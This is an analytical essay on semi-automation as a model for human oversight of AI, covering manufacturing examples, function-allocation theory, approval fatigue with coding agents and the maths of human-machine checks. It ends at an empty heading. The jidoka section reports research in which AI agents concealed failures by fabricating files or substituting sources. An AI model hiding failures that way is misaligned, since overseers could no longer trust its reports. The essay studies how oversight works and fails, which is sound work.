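# Semi-automation as a model for human oversight of AI

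## What semi-automation means and what is claimed for it

Semi-automation is a way of organising work in which people carry out some steps of a process and machines carry out the others, usually in an order set by a computer controller. The term comes from manufacturing, but it also fits much of today's work with artificial intelligence (AI), in which software drafts a text, sorts a queue or proposes an action, and a person finishes, checks or approves the result. Advocates favour keeping people in the process because it may preserve jobs and because people may catch the machine's errors. These two reasons often appear together, although evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

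### From manual to fully automated

In a manual process, a worker performs every step, with hand tools or none. A semi-automated machine performs part of each work cycle under program control, and a worker does the rest, such as loading and unloading the machine. A fully automated machine runs for more than one cycle without anyone attending it, so a moulding machine that someone empties every hundredth cycle is fully automated. Engineers usually also class an oil refinery as fully automated, even though operators watch it continuously, because the operators step in only to adjust settings or deal with trouble.

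Semi-automation requires a human step, a point where a person must act, check or approve before the work goes on, so a person's presence alone doesn't show that a system is semi-automated. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, gives the simple example of a slow-running press. The operator places the stock, sees that it sits properly, starts the stroke and takes out the finished part. The press stops producing parts if the operator walks away. Sprovieri (2023), in *Manual, Semiautomatic or Fully Automatic?*, calls semi-automatic systems the broadest part of the range from manual to fully automatic. They run from systems where a worker only loads a machine to those where workers check the product at every station.

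### One cell, step by step

For *Model-based operator guidance in interactive, semi-automated production processes*, Langer (2014) built a semi-automated cell that packs resin-bonded sand into a box, called a flask, to make the mould for a large casting. Foundry workers traditionally do this job by hand. In the cell, a robot does the physical work while the operator stands at a touch panel, away from the dust and chemicals.

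1. The robot moves a 3D sensor along the flask, and the controller turns the readings into a model of the flask on the panel.
2. If the flask is not yet full, the controller calculates how much sand each part of it needs and a path for the sand mixer. Filling starts only when the operator confirms.
3. The robot adds a loose layer of sand, and the sensor measures the flask again.
4. The operator places or corrects markers on the model to show where the sand needs compacting. The controller works out the height and pressure for each spot and waits for another confirmation.
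5. The robot compacts the sand and records the compaction at each spot. Where the figure falls short of the plan, the operator decides whether the robot should go over the spot again.
6. Once the flask is full, the robot levels the surface, measures it a last time and goes into standby.

Langer let the controller carry out routine actions such as tool changes without the operator's confirmation, so that the operator could attend to decisions that affect the quality of the mould. But the operator may miss some of the machine's errors, because the model on the panel replaces the old inspection on foot. A faulty sensor could mislead the controller and the operator in the same way.

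Each cycle also depends on a signal to the controller that a human step is over. *Pusiau automatizuoto pavaros mazgo surinkimo proceso kūrimas* (Rimkus, 2026), a Lithuanian master's thesis on assembling a drive unit, lists these signals. A lock holds the part in place while the worker lifts a bottle of adhesive from its holder, which trips a switch, and then drives four screws with a screwdriver that has a button on it. After four presses and the return of the bottle, the lock opens and the worker can slide the part to the next position. An accidental press counts as a screw, however, so Rimkus put four sensors in the next station to detect the screws. The adhesive switch has a similar weakness, because it registers only that the bottle left its holder and came back, not whether the worker applied any adhesive. A click on "approve" in an AI tool likewise shows that someone clicked, but doesn't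 show that they reviewed the output.

### Why firms stop short of full automation

Firms usually give complexity, low volume or flexibility as the reason for semi-automating. Sprovieri describes a line that assembles and tests a car component, where some parts were too large and oddly shaped for ordinary feeding equipment. Full automation would have required a camera-guided robot to pick them out of bins, with a custom gripper for each component, which the customer could not afford. One operator now loads several of the parts by hand, which also reduced the number of stations. Complexity ruled out full automation here by making it too expensive, as it probably often does. Volume matters for the same reason, because a firm that needs millions of units a year can spread the cost of full automation over far more units than a firm with short runs.

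Flexibility matters where products keep changing. *Learning-based Stage Verification System in Manual Assembly Scenarios* (2025) suggests that manual assembly survives partly because it adapts easily to new parts and requirements. In *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots*, Schmidbauer (2022) found that the cheapest division of work between a person and a collaborative robot changes with batch size, so no fixed division will be the cheapest for every order.

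The argument that some tasks are too complex for robots is getting weaker. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), robots with learned, camera-based controllers inserted and soldered cables on a working production line. They were trained on about 20 minutes of data for cable insertion and 4 minutes for soldering. People still had to demonstrate corrections where the first version failed, and one of its main faults was failing to detect when it had completed a task successfully. Even so, steps that people do only because robots cannot may soon be automated.

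### Keeping jobs

The encyclopedia entry on manual labour describes semi-automation as an alternative to displacing workers, but it cites no source for this. None of the reasons above involves protecting employment.

A semi-automated line employs more people than a fully automated one would, but it may employ fewer than the manual line it replaces. *Man, machine and work in a digital twin setup* (2020) describes a company where two workers assembled battery packs for hospital beds in eight tasks, one for each part. The designers gave four of these tasks to a robot and left four to people, aiming to make the same number of packs in fewer working hours.

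Langer's foundry cell, by contrast, was meant to fill a labour shortage. Forecasts showed the German workforce shrinking and ageing, and skilled moulders were becoming hard to find. Unions can also bargain to keep a human step, as dockworkers have over semi-automated port cranes, but then it is the contract that protects the job. Schmidbauer warns that the usual ways of dividing tasks between people and machines make work monotonous, give workers fewer chances to learn and erode their competence.

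### Catching errors

Semi-automation is said to be more reliable because people notice things machines miss. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, says that in quality control, workers can spot a wide range of faults and decide immediately what to do about an unexpected one. This is plausible, but many of the measured gains from semi-automated assembly come from machines checking people.

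*Development and Implementation of a Smart Single-Station Manual Assembly Cell* (Shinde, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a workbench fitted out for novices. A green light shows which bin to take the next part from, a sensor detects the pick, a screen plays a video of the assembly step, and a buzzer sounds if the worker reaches into the wrong bin or takes too long. At the end, the worker inspects the product and puts it in an "OK" or "Not OK" bin, and a counter records the choice. Five novices each ran 20 cycles at the old bench and 20 at the new one. Errors fell by 71% and cycle time by 22.5%. Five workers are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, and Shinde and colleagues call the study exploratory.

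Rimkus reports a similar gain, with cycle time falling by about 16% and an average risk score falling from 224 to 46. The score multiplies ratings of how serious, frequent and hard to detect each fault is, so it reflects an engineer's judgement rather than a count of bad parts. A screwdriver stand described in Assembly Magazine works on the same principle. The worker can tighten screws only in the correct order, and if one is faulty, work stops until the worker fixes it.

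These are good reasons to let machines guide people through an assembly, but they provide little evidence of how well people catch machines' errors, which human oversight of AI relies on.

Most research on that question does not use the word "semi-automation". Engineers and psychologists write about function allocation, the decision about which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing* (2008) calls it task allocation, and separates the automation of physical work from the automation of information and decisions. When a person and a machine inspect the same items, researchers call it hybrid inspection.

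### Four kinds of human step

A person can come into a partly automated process in four ways, and all of them occur in work with AI.

- The person does part of the work. A doctor examines a patient while software writes up the consultation.
- The person finishes what the machine began. A translator corrects and polishes a machine translation.
- The person checks the machine's output. A radiologist looks again at scans in which software found no tumour.
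- The person approves the machine's next action. An AI coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks on its own, proposes to delete a folder and waits for its user to accept or refuse. A point like this is an approval gate.

One worker may do several of these steps. Langer's operator places markers, judges the compaction and confirms before the robot moves. Each kind of step gives the person different evidence. The doctor has the patient in the room. The translator has to go through the text line by line anyway, so will notice some errors. The radiologist has a finished result and no reason to search it except to check it. The agent's user sees only a proposed action and has to predict its effects, but can prevent damage by refusing it, whereas a later check can only find the damage.

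Any of the four can provide paid work. For reliability, the person's presence counts only if it changes what happens to the machine's errors.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a human step whose outcome hardly depends on whether the machine was right. One can test for it by comparing how often the person accepts correct outputs with how often they accept wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 98% of correct outputs and 95% of wrong ones is close to a rubber stamp, because the gap is only 3 percentage points. If the reviewer instead accepts 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the gap is 50 points. That reviewer stops most of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct outputs.

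The overall approval rate doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 outputs approves 99% of the total, but so does one who rejects 10 at random and catches, on average, a tenth of an error. Telling the two reviewers apart requires cases where the right answer is known, either because someone planted errors in advance or because later events revealed it.

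The two ways of going wrong have names. A miss is a real fault that the checker passes as good, and a false alarm is a good item that the checker flags as faulty. If *m* is the share of faulty items missed and *f* the share of good items flagged, the gap in the test is

(1 − *f*) − *m*.

It is zero whenever *m* + *f* = 1. This is true of someone who accepts everything (*m* = 1, *f* = 0) and of someone who refuses everything (*m* = 0, *f* = 1). By this test both are rubber stamps, because their decisions don't depend on the item.

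People who are not careless by nature can still end up barely checking a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow that output, or rely on the lack of a warning, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. A pharmacist might dispense a dose that looks too high because the software suggested it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Drawing on earlier research, Langer lists self-confidence, workload, fatigue and the risk involved as factors that affect how far people trust a machine.

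Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. A person who knows that software has already checked a file may therefore check it less carefully. People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect, so a more accurate machine can make its remaining errors harder for a person to find.

In a blinded check, the second checker does not see the first result and so cannot copy it. Blinding does not address rarity, and a checker who knows that someone else is also looking can still put in less effort.

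## Theories of which tasks to give people and which to give machines

One approach to function allocation is to give each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to plan research on the human side of air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) included a list comparing people with machines that most later work on the subject starts from.

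| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
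| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin a correction, much longer than an autopilot would take. Other entries, such as judgement, rested on informed opinion. An experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar cases, which no machine of 1951 could do.

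Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and their list of human strengths has become less accurate. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) acknowledged that computers were by then competing with people at recognising faces, reading lips and learning from data. They still thought the broad division held, with people improvising and keeping track of the bigger picture. Developers now build AI agents to choose their own steps, which is much of what the list meant by flexibility. An entry on the list therefore justifies keeping a person in a job only while that entry remains accurate.

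In the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues made a comparison that is more relevant to oversight than the list. They compared four arrangements: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with help from machines. They doubted that a human monitor would work well, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and someone who takes over in an emergency needs to know what the air traffic was doing just beforehand. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The sensors and locks that catch assembly workers' mistakes follow this principle. Fitts and colleagues wanted researchers to test their view of human monitors in various workplaces, so they did not regard it as settled.

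### Why machines do not simply replace people

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. To compare the two at a task, an engineer has to describe it in a machine's terms. But if someone can describe a task that precisely, someone can probably build a machine to do it. Jordan concluded that the more comparable people are to machines, the less anyone needs the people, and that designers should ask how the two complement each other. Fitts had noticed much the same paradox a year earlier, and de Winter and Dodou quote his later verdict that the list was "trivial and somewhat misleading".

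Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the assumption that when a machine takes over one task, the rest of the work stays the same. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* defines it as the belief that automation can replace human action with no wider effect than higher output. A programmer who hands the writing of code to an AI agent, for example, now has to write instructions, read unfamiliar code and decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of which tasks go to people and which to machines with "How do we make them get along together?"

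De Winter and Dodou point out that this question gives a designer little help in deciding whether to automate a particular step. They defend the list as a rough theory of what firms automate, not as a design method. It does fairly well as a theory, since firms have mostly automated routine work first. Designers who wanted to use it as a method lacked data. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 review which complained that function-allocation methods assumed designers had the measurements of human performance they needed to compare people with machines.

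For human oversight, I think the objection is stronger than the defence, because automation creates the job of checking the machine's output. Comparing how well people and machines did the original task can't show how well people will do that checking.

### Skill on a rising scale of mechanisation

James Bright of Harvard Business School studied how mechanisation affected the skill workers needed. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), he argued that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. For *Automation and Management* (1958), he visited about a dozen advanced American plants and graded their operations on a scale of 17 levels. The lowest levels are the bare hand, the hand tool and the powered hand tool. Further up, machines follow a fixed cycle or a program, and above that they measure the work and signal the result. At the highest levels, machines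 correct their own performance or anticipate the adjustments needed. One production line may include operations at many levels.

Bright found that the skill operators needed rose as they moved from hand tools to powered machines that they steered themselves, then fell as the machines took over the steering. With the most advanced machines, operators did little but watch. Many people had expected more advanced machines to need more skilled operators. The pattern is Bright's judgement from plant visits, and it covers only operators. The people who design and repair the machines may well need more skill.

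Even if semi-automation protects jobs, it can lower their grade. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, quotes Bright's warning that a careful evaluation will often rate the automated job lower than the job it replaced.

### How monitoring erodes skill

Bright's finding makes most sense while the machine is working normally. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the operator when the machine fails. She starts with designers who try to remove the operator, whom they consider unreliable, from the system. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. In an automated plant, the operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone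 who can.

Operators who only watch an automated process don't maintain the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Without practice, experienced operators start to perform like inexperienced ones. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build, and a sudden failure doesn't allow that time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

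She worried that automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators. Their successors would have no such skills to lose.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

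Operators would face a harder problem even if their attention never lapsed. A firm may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggests a period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Procedures can't replace this practice, since they can't cover every event. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on those people to think for themselves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although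 few of their solutions would work without it.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, some of which limit how widely it applies. In one study that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a busy cockpit simulator. So automation can also free people's attention for the tasks that need it.

### Does the argument apply to AI agents?

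Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent is supposed to supervise it while also finishing a job. The agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can review them, and keeps asking for permission. Users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work they are judging, and beginners may never learn it.

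Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's argument. AI companies train models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

This position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence on coding agents includes developers' own accounts of boredom and distraction. A study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI shows little about whether they would catch an error. The more direct measurements of lost skill come from studies of doctors.

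Even good evidence from control rooms might not apply to office work. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and observed that research in this field mostly concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies. It concluded that the field's findings can't be applied directly to business process automation.

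The biggest difference is time, because an agent waits at an approval gate while a pilot can't pause a falling aircraft. Developers can also undo most changes to code. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Her worry about people having to take over suddenly therefore applies to only some of what agents do, such as deleting a live database or sending a payment.

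Attention also fails in a different way when people must respond to frequent requests. The vigilance experiments studied people to whom almost nothing happened, while an agent's user may face a stream of requests, even if harmful ones are rare. The half-hour limit is therefore little evidence about approval fatigue.

People can sometimes check a machine's work even when the machine is better at the task. A developer who couldn't have written a program can still run it and see whether it gives the right answer. This works when the developer knows the right answer and which cases to try, but it works badly for security flaws that ordinary use never reveals.

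Of Bainbridge's arguments, the one about skill applies most closely to coding agents. A developer who hasn't written the code doesn't have a clear picture of how it works, much like an operator called to an unfamiliar plant. Bainbridge also notes that an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control. A coding agent can similarly work around an error without fixing its cause, leaving the developer with a program that appears to work.

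One reply is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

Some of their remedies, such as regular practice without AI, resemble Bainbridge's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users afterwards which errors were planted may limit this loss of trust, since they could then distinguish those errors from the agent's own.

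### Automating a task stage by stage

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, whereas much of the debate over which tasks to give machines treats a task as something a machine either does or doesn't do. For decisions, the three researchers used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

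*Impacts of machine learning on work* uses the same four stages to assess which parts of a task a system could perform without human intervention. The method also works for AI coding. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it.

| Stage | Agent | Developer | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the code and payment logs | Describes the problem and grants access | High |
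| Analysing it | Traces the second charge to a repeated request | Reads the explanation | High |
| Selecting an action | Proposes one change | Accepts or refuses it | Middle (level 5) |
| Carrying it out | Edits the files and runs the tests | Releases the new version to customers | High for editing, low for release |

If the developer lets the agent make changes without asking, only the third row moves up the scale. If the developer keeps the approval gate, the first two rows still limit what the gate can achieve, because the developer judges the proposal on information that the agent selected. If the agent never opened a file containing a second cause of double charges, its proposed change would look complete, and a careful reviewer might well accept it. Langer's foundry operator has the same problem when a faulty sensor sends bad data to the model on the panel. Looking through a few payment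 logs before reading the agent's explanation might help more than examining the proposed edit more closely.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended choosing the degree of automation by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were more willing to automate the first two stages heavily than to automate high-risk decisions. The double-charge example suggests a limit to that advice, because heavy automation of the early stages can largely determine a decision that is formally left to a person.

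The model is more useful for describing a system than for predicting how people will perform in it. Vu and colleagues summarise the usual expectation that higher levels of automation reduce workload but leave people less aware of the situation and more likely to miss failures. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, describe a frustrating discrepancy between such predictions and real-life observations. They agree with another researcher that teamwork and trust probably matter, in addition to how people process information.

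### Machines that stop when something is wrong

Toyota's principle of jidoka, sometimes translated as "automation with a human touch", divides work by whether anything has gone wrong. An early example is Sakichi Toyoda's loom, which stopped itself when a thread broke or ran out. A machine stops when it detects an abnormality. A person then corrects the immediate fault, looks for its cause and changes the process so that the fault does not happen again. Workers who notice a fault can also stop the line.

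Under this rule nobody has to watch a machine that is running well, which avoids the vigilance problem. The rule also fits Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The worker arrives at a stopped machine knowing that something is wrong, and each investigation gives some practice in understanding the machine. If stops become very rare, though, workers lose that practice, and Bainbridge's problem returns.

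Jidoka gives people authority over the process. *The Automated Workplace* contrasts national labour practices and describes fully mechanised American factories where workers were not allowed to stop the moving line, so a worker who saw a fault might have to let it pass. But jidoka does not guarantee employment, because one worker can look after several machines when only the stopped ones need attention.

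The rule depends on the machine detecting its own faults. A loom can do this when a thread breaks, because the break can trigger the stopping mechanism directly. The same mechanism would not stop a loom that was weaving the wrong pattern with unbroken threads.

Jidoka, in which a machine stops when it detects a fault, is harder to apply to AI agents. A crash is easy to detect, but a program can also run normally while charging the wrong amount. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not reach with others. An agent's own report that all is well is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to stop it.

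Checks outside the agent are a better basis for deciding when to call a person. A separate program can test the code, confirm that a file exists or compare the agent's account with the log of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't. But these checks can stop the work only for faults they can detect, and no one is called about the others.

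## The arithmetic of adding a human check

How much a human check adds depends partly on which items the person sees. Under an either-rejects rule, the machine and the person can each reject an item, so a fault gets through only if both miss it. For example, a radiologist might recheck scans in which software found no tumour. Under a flags-only rule, the person reviews only the items the machine flags, so the pair stops a fault only if the machine flags it and the person agrees. For example, fraud software might list suspicious payments for a bank employee, who decides which to block.

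### What each rule catches

Here *m* is the share of faults that the machine detects (in the rubber-stamp test it was the share missed), and *h* is the share that the person detects. Assume that the two detections are independent, meaning that the person is as likely to detect a fault the machine missed as one it caught.

Under either-rejects, the machine misses a share 1 − *m* of the faults, and the person misses a share 1 − *h* of those. Together they detect

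1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

Under flags-only, the person sees only the share *m* that the machine flagged and confirms a share *h* of it. Together they detect

*mh*.

If the machine catches 90% of faults (*m* = 0.9) and the person catches 80% of the faults they check (*h* = 0.8), the machine alone finds 90 of every 100 faults. Under either-rejects, the person also finds 8 of the 10 that the machine missed, which raises detection by 8 points to 98%. Under flags-only, the person never sees those 10 and wrongly clears 18 of the 90 that the machine flagged, which lowers detection by 18 points to 72%.

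False alarms follow the same pattern. If the machine flags a share *a* of good items and the person flags a share *b*, the either-rejects rule rejects 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of them and the flags-only rule rejects *ab*. The table uses invented false-alarm rates of 5% for the machine and 2% for the person, in a batch of 10,000 items with 100 faults.

| | Machine alone | Either-rejects | Flags-only |
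|---|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped, of 100 | 90 | 98 | 72 |
| Good items rejected, of 9,900 | 495 | 683 | 10 |
| Items the person examines | 0 | 9,415 | 585 |

Flags-only makes sense when false alarms do a lot of harm, as when a bank freezes an honest customer's account, but it can't make the pair detect more faults than the machine alone. For this reason, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, prefer either-rejects for a cancer test. Either-rejects also gives people about 16 times as many items to check in this example, which provides more paid work but costs the employer more.

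A careless person does more damage under flags-only than under either-rejects. Accepting everything under either-rejects adds nothing, but the machine's 90 rejections still stand. Under flags-only, the machine can't reject anything by itself, so a person who clears every flag lets all 100 faults through.

Many approval gates for AI agents are flags-only systems. A separate program scores each action the agent proposes, and only those it rates as risky wait for a person's approval. If the program misses 30% of harmful actions, even a perfect reviewer can stop at most 70% of them. If every action needs approval, there is no filter, and the detection rate is the reviewer's own rate, *h*.

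These formulas treat *h* and *b* as fixed, but if an inspector rejects items more readily, they find more faults and also reject more good items. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people adjusted their decisions to how likely faults were and what mistakes cost, but they often used simpler rules, such as accepting or rejecting every possible defect they found.

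### When both miss the same faults

The 98% figure holds only if the person's misses are independent of the machine's. The machine misses 10 of the 100 faults, so the person can improve detection only by finding some of those 10. A person who finds 84% of them leaves 1.6 faults undetected, and one who finds 66% leaves 3.4. A person who tends to miss the same faults as the machine, and finds only 20% of the 10, leaves 8. In the circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspecting alone found 84% of faults and people inspecting after a robot found 66%. The other numbers here are illustrative.

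The person who finds only 2 of the machine's 10 misses could still be a good inspector. If that person also finds 78 of the 90 faults the machine caught, their overall detection rate is 80%, the same *h* as before. So that rate doesn't show how much a reviewer adds. An employer would need to test the reviewer on faults the machine missed.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that allow for this overlap. They add a covariance, *c*, to the independent result:

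- share that both miss = (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*) + *c*
- share that both detect = *mh* + *c*

In the example, *c* is 0.06. Either-rejects detection falls from 98% to 92%, while flags-only detection rises from 72% to 78%, because the person now agrees with more of the machine's correct flags.

Overlap affects detection and false alarms only within limits. With *m* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, either-rejects always detects between 90% and 100% of faults, and flags-only between 70% and 80%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the lower limit for flags-only as *m* + *h* − 1 and the upper limit for false alarms under either-rejects as *a* + *b*, which is 7% in the table's example. An organisation that doesn't know the overlap can therefore still calculate a maximum false-alarm rate, but it can't tell whether the person will catch all of the machine's misses or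 none.

Some overlap is likely even if the person never sees the machine's answer, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard. The machine misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the person misses 5% and 35%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. But they both miss 0.1% of the easy faults and 6.3% of the hard ones. That is 3.2% of all faults, compared with 2% if their misses were independent.

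*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI that writes and tests software. It cites a classic experiment in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ghanem proposes a way to measure the overlap between a program's builder and its checker. Researchers plant flaws that don't come from the builder, then divide the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on the planted ones. A result of 1 means independence. A reviewer who missed 20% of planted flaws but 60% of an AI's own flaws would score 3. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Hiding the verdict removes that source of overlap, but doesn't make difficult faults easier to find.

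Fanshawe and colleagues give a medical example of how misleading it can be to assume that two checks are independent. A stool test caught 9 of 10 bowel cancers. Repeating the test and counting either positive result would catch 99.0% if the two results were independent, and 92.2% if their correlation were 0.75. In the patient records, the repeat missed the same cancer as the first test, so detection stayed at 90.0%, while 48 more of the 1,299 healthy patients tested positive. Ten cancers are too few to show that repeating the test never helps, but the example shows that a second check can add false alarms without catching anything new.

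The overlap between what two checks miss can also be lower than chance. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two COVID-19 tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. The antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may be gone, so each test works best when the other is likely to fail. Similarly, a person who runs a program can catch errors that software reading its code misses.

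Adding more people brings the same problem. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if one inspector detects 70% of targets, two independent inspectors would detect 91% and three would detect 97.3%. But Cymek warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent. Later checkers also face rarer faults. In the batch of 10,000, one item in 100 is faulty at the start, but only about one in 940 of the items the machine passes is faulty. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes detection falling with each successive reinspection, as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

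### When it is rational to defer to the machine

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the results are:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 720 | 180 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 |

The person and the machine disagree on 260 questions. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The person is right in 80 cases, or 31% (0.08/0.26), and the machine in the other 180. A person who can't tell which cases are which does best by always deferring to the machine, which gives 90% accuracy. Overriding the machine in a random half of the disagreements gives 85%. So a conscientious person who wants the most correct answers may end up approving everything the machine says.

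The 31% figure assumes that the two make errors independently. If they never made the same error, the person would be right in 100 of 300 disagreements, still only a third. The advice to defer holds whatever the overlap in errors, because the less accurate party is wrong in most disagreements.

A person can improve on the machine if they have separate information or a sense of when the machine fails. A loan officer may know that an applicant lost a job yesterday, or a translator may have noticed that the software mishandles idioms. If this knowledge led the person to override the machine in 60 of the 80 cases where it was wrong and only 20 of the 180 where it was right, accuracy would rise to 94%.

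Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general condition. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when more than half of the person's overrides are right. They then examine seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three studies. In each of the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and no more than half of the clinicians' overrides were right.

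A person's confidence alone is a poor guide to when to override the machine. Suppose a person is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, and 95 of them are right. The machine disagrees with 8 of the 100, including all 5 that are wrong. The person was 95% sure of each of those 8 answers, but only 3 were right.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this problem affects every fixed rule for turning two parties' stated probabilities into a yes or no. They assume that each party's probabilities are accurate on average, as the 95% is here. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations. The exception is that it can follow the other party when that party is certain, which suggests using a person to catch only obvious errors. The theorem shows that success needs something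 more, such as independent errors or a record of who tends to be right when the two disagree, not that combining judgements usually fails.

Disagreement is still useful to someone who can investigate further. In the table above, the machine is wrong in 31% of the cases where it and the person disagree, and in under 3% of those where they agree. The 260 disagreements contain 80 of the machine's 100 errors, so a third check on those cases, such as running a test, could find most of the errors without relying on the person to settle the disagreements. This works only if the person answers before seeing the machine's answer.

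The case for deferring also assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is often untrue when an AI agent asks for permission. But the person's objections are less reliable when harmful actions are rare. Suppose only 1% of actions are harmful, and the machine is still 90% accurate and the person 80% accurate on both harmful and harmless actions. When the person objects to an action that the machine considers safe, the objection is right less than once in 200 times. Refusing would be better only if approving a harmful action were over 220 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That could be true of deleting a live database, but it is unlikely for an edit that a developer can undo.

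### How workload changes the result

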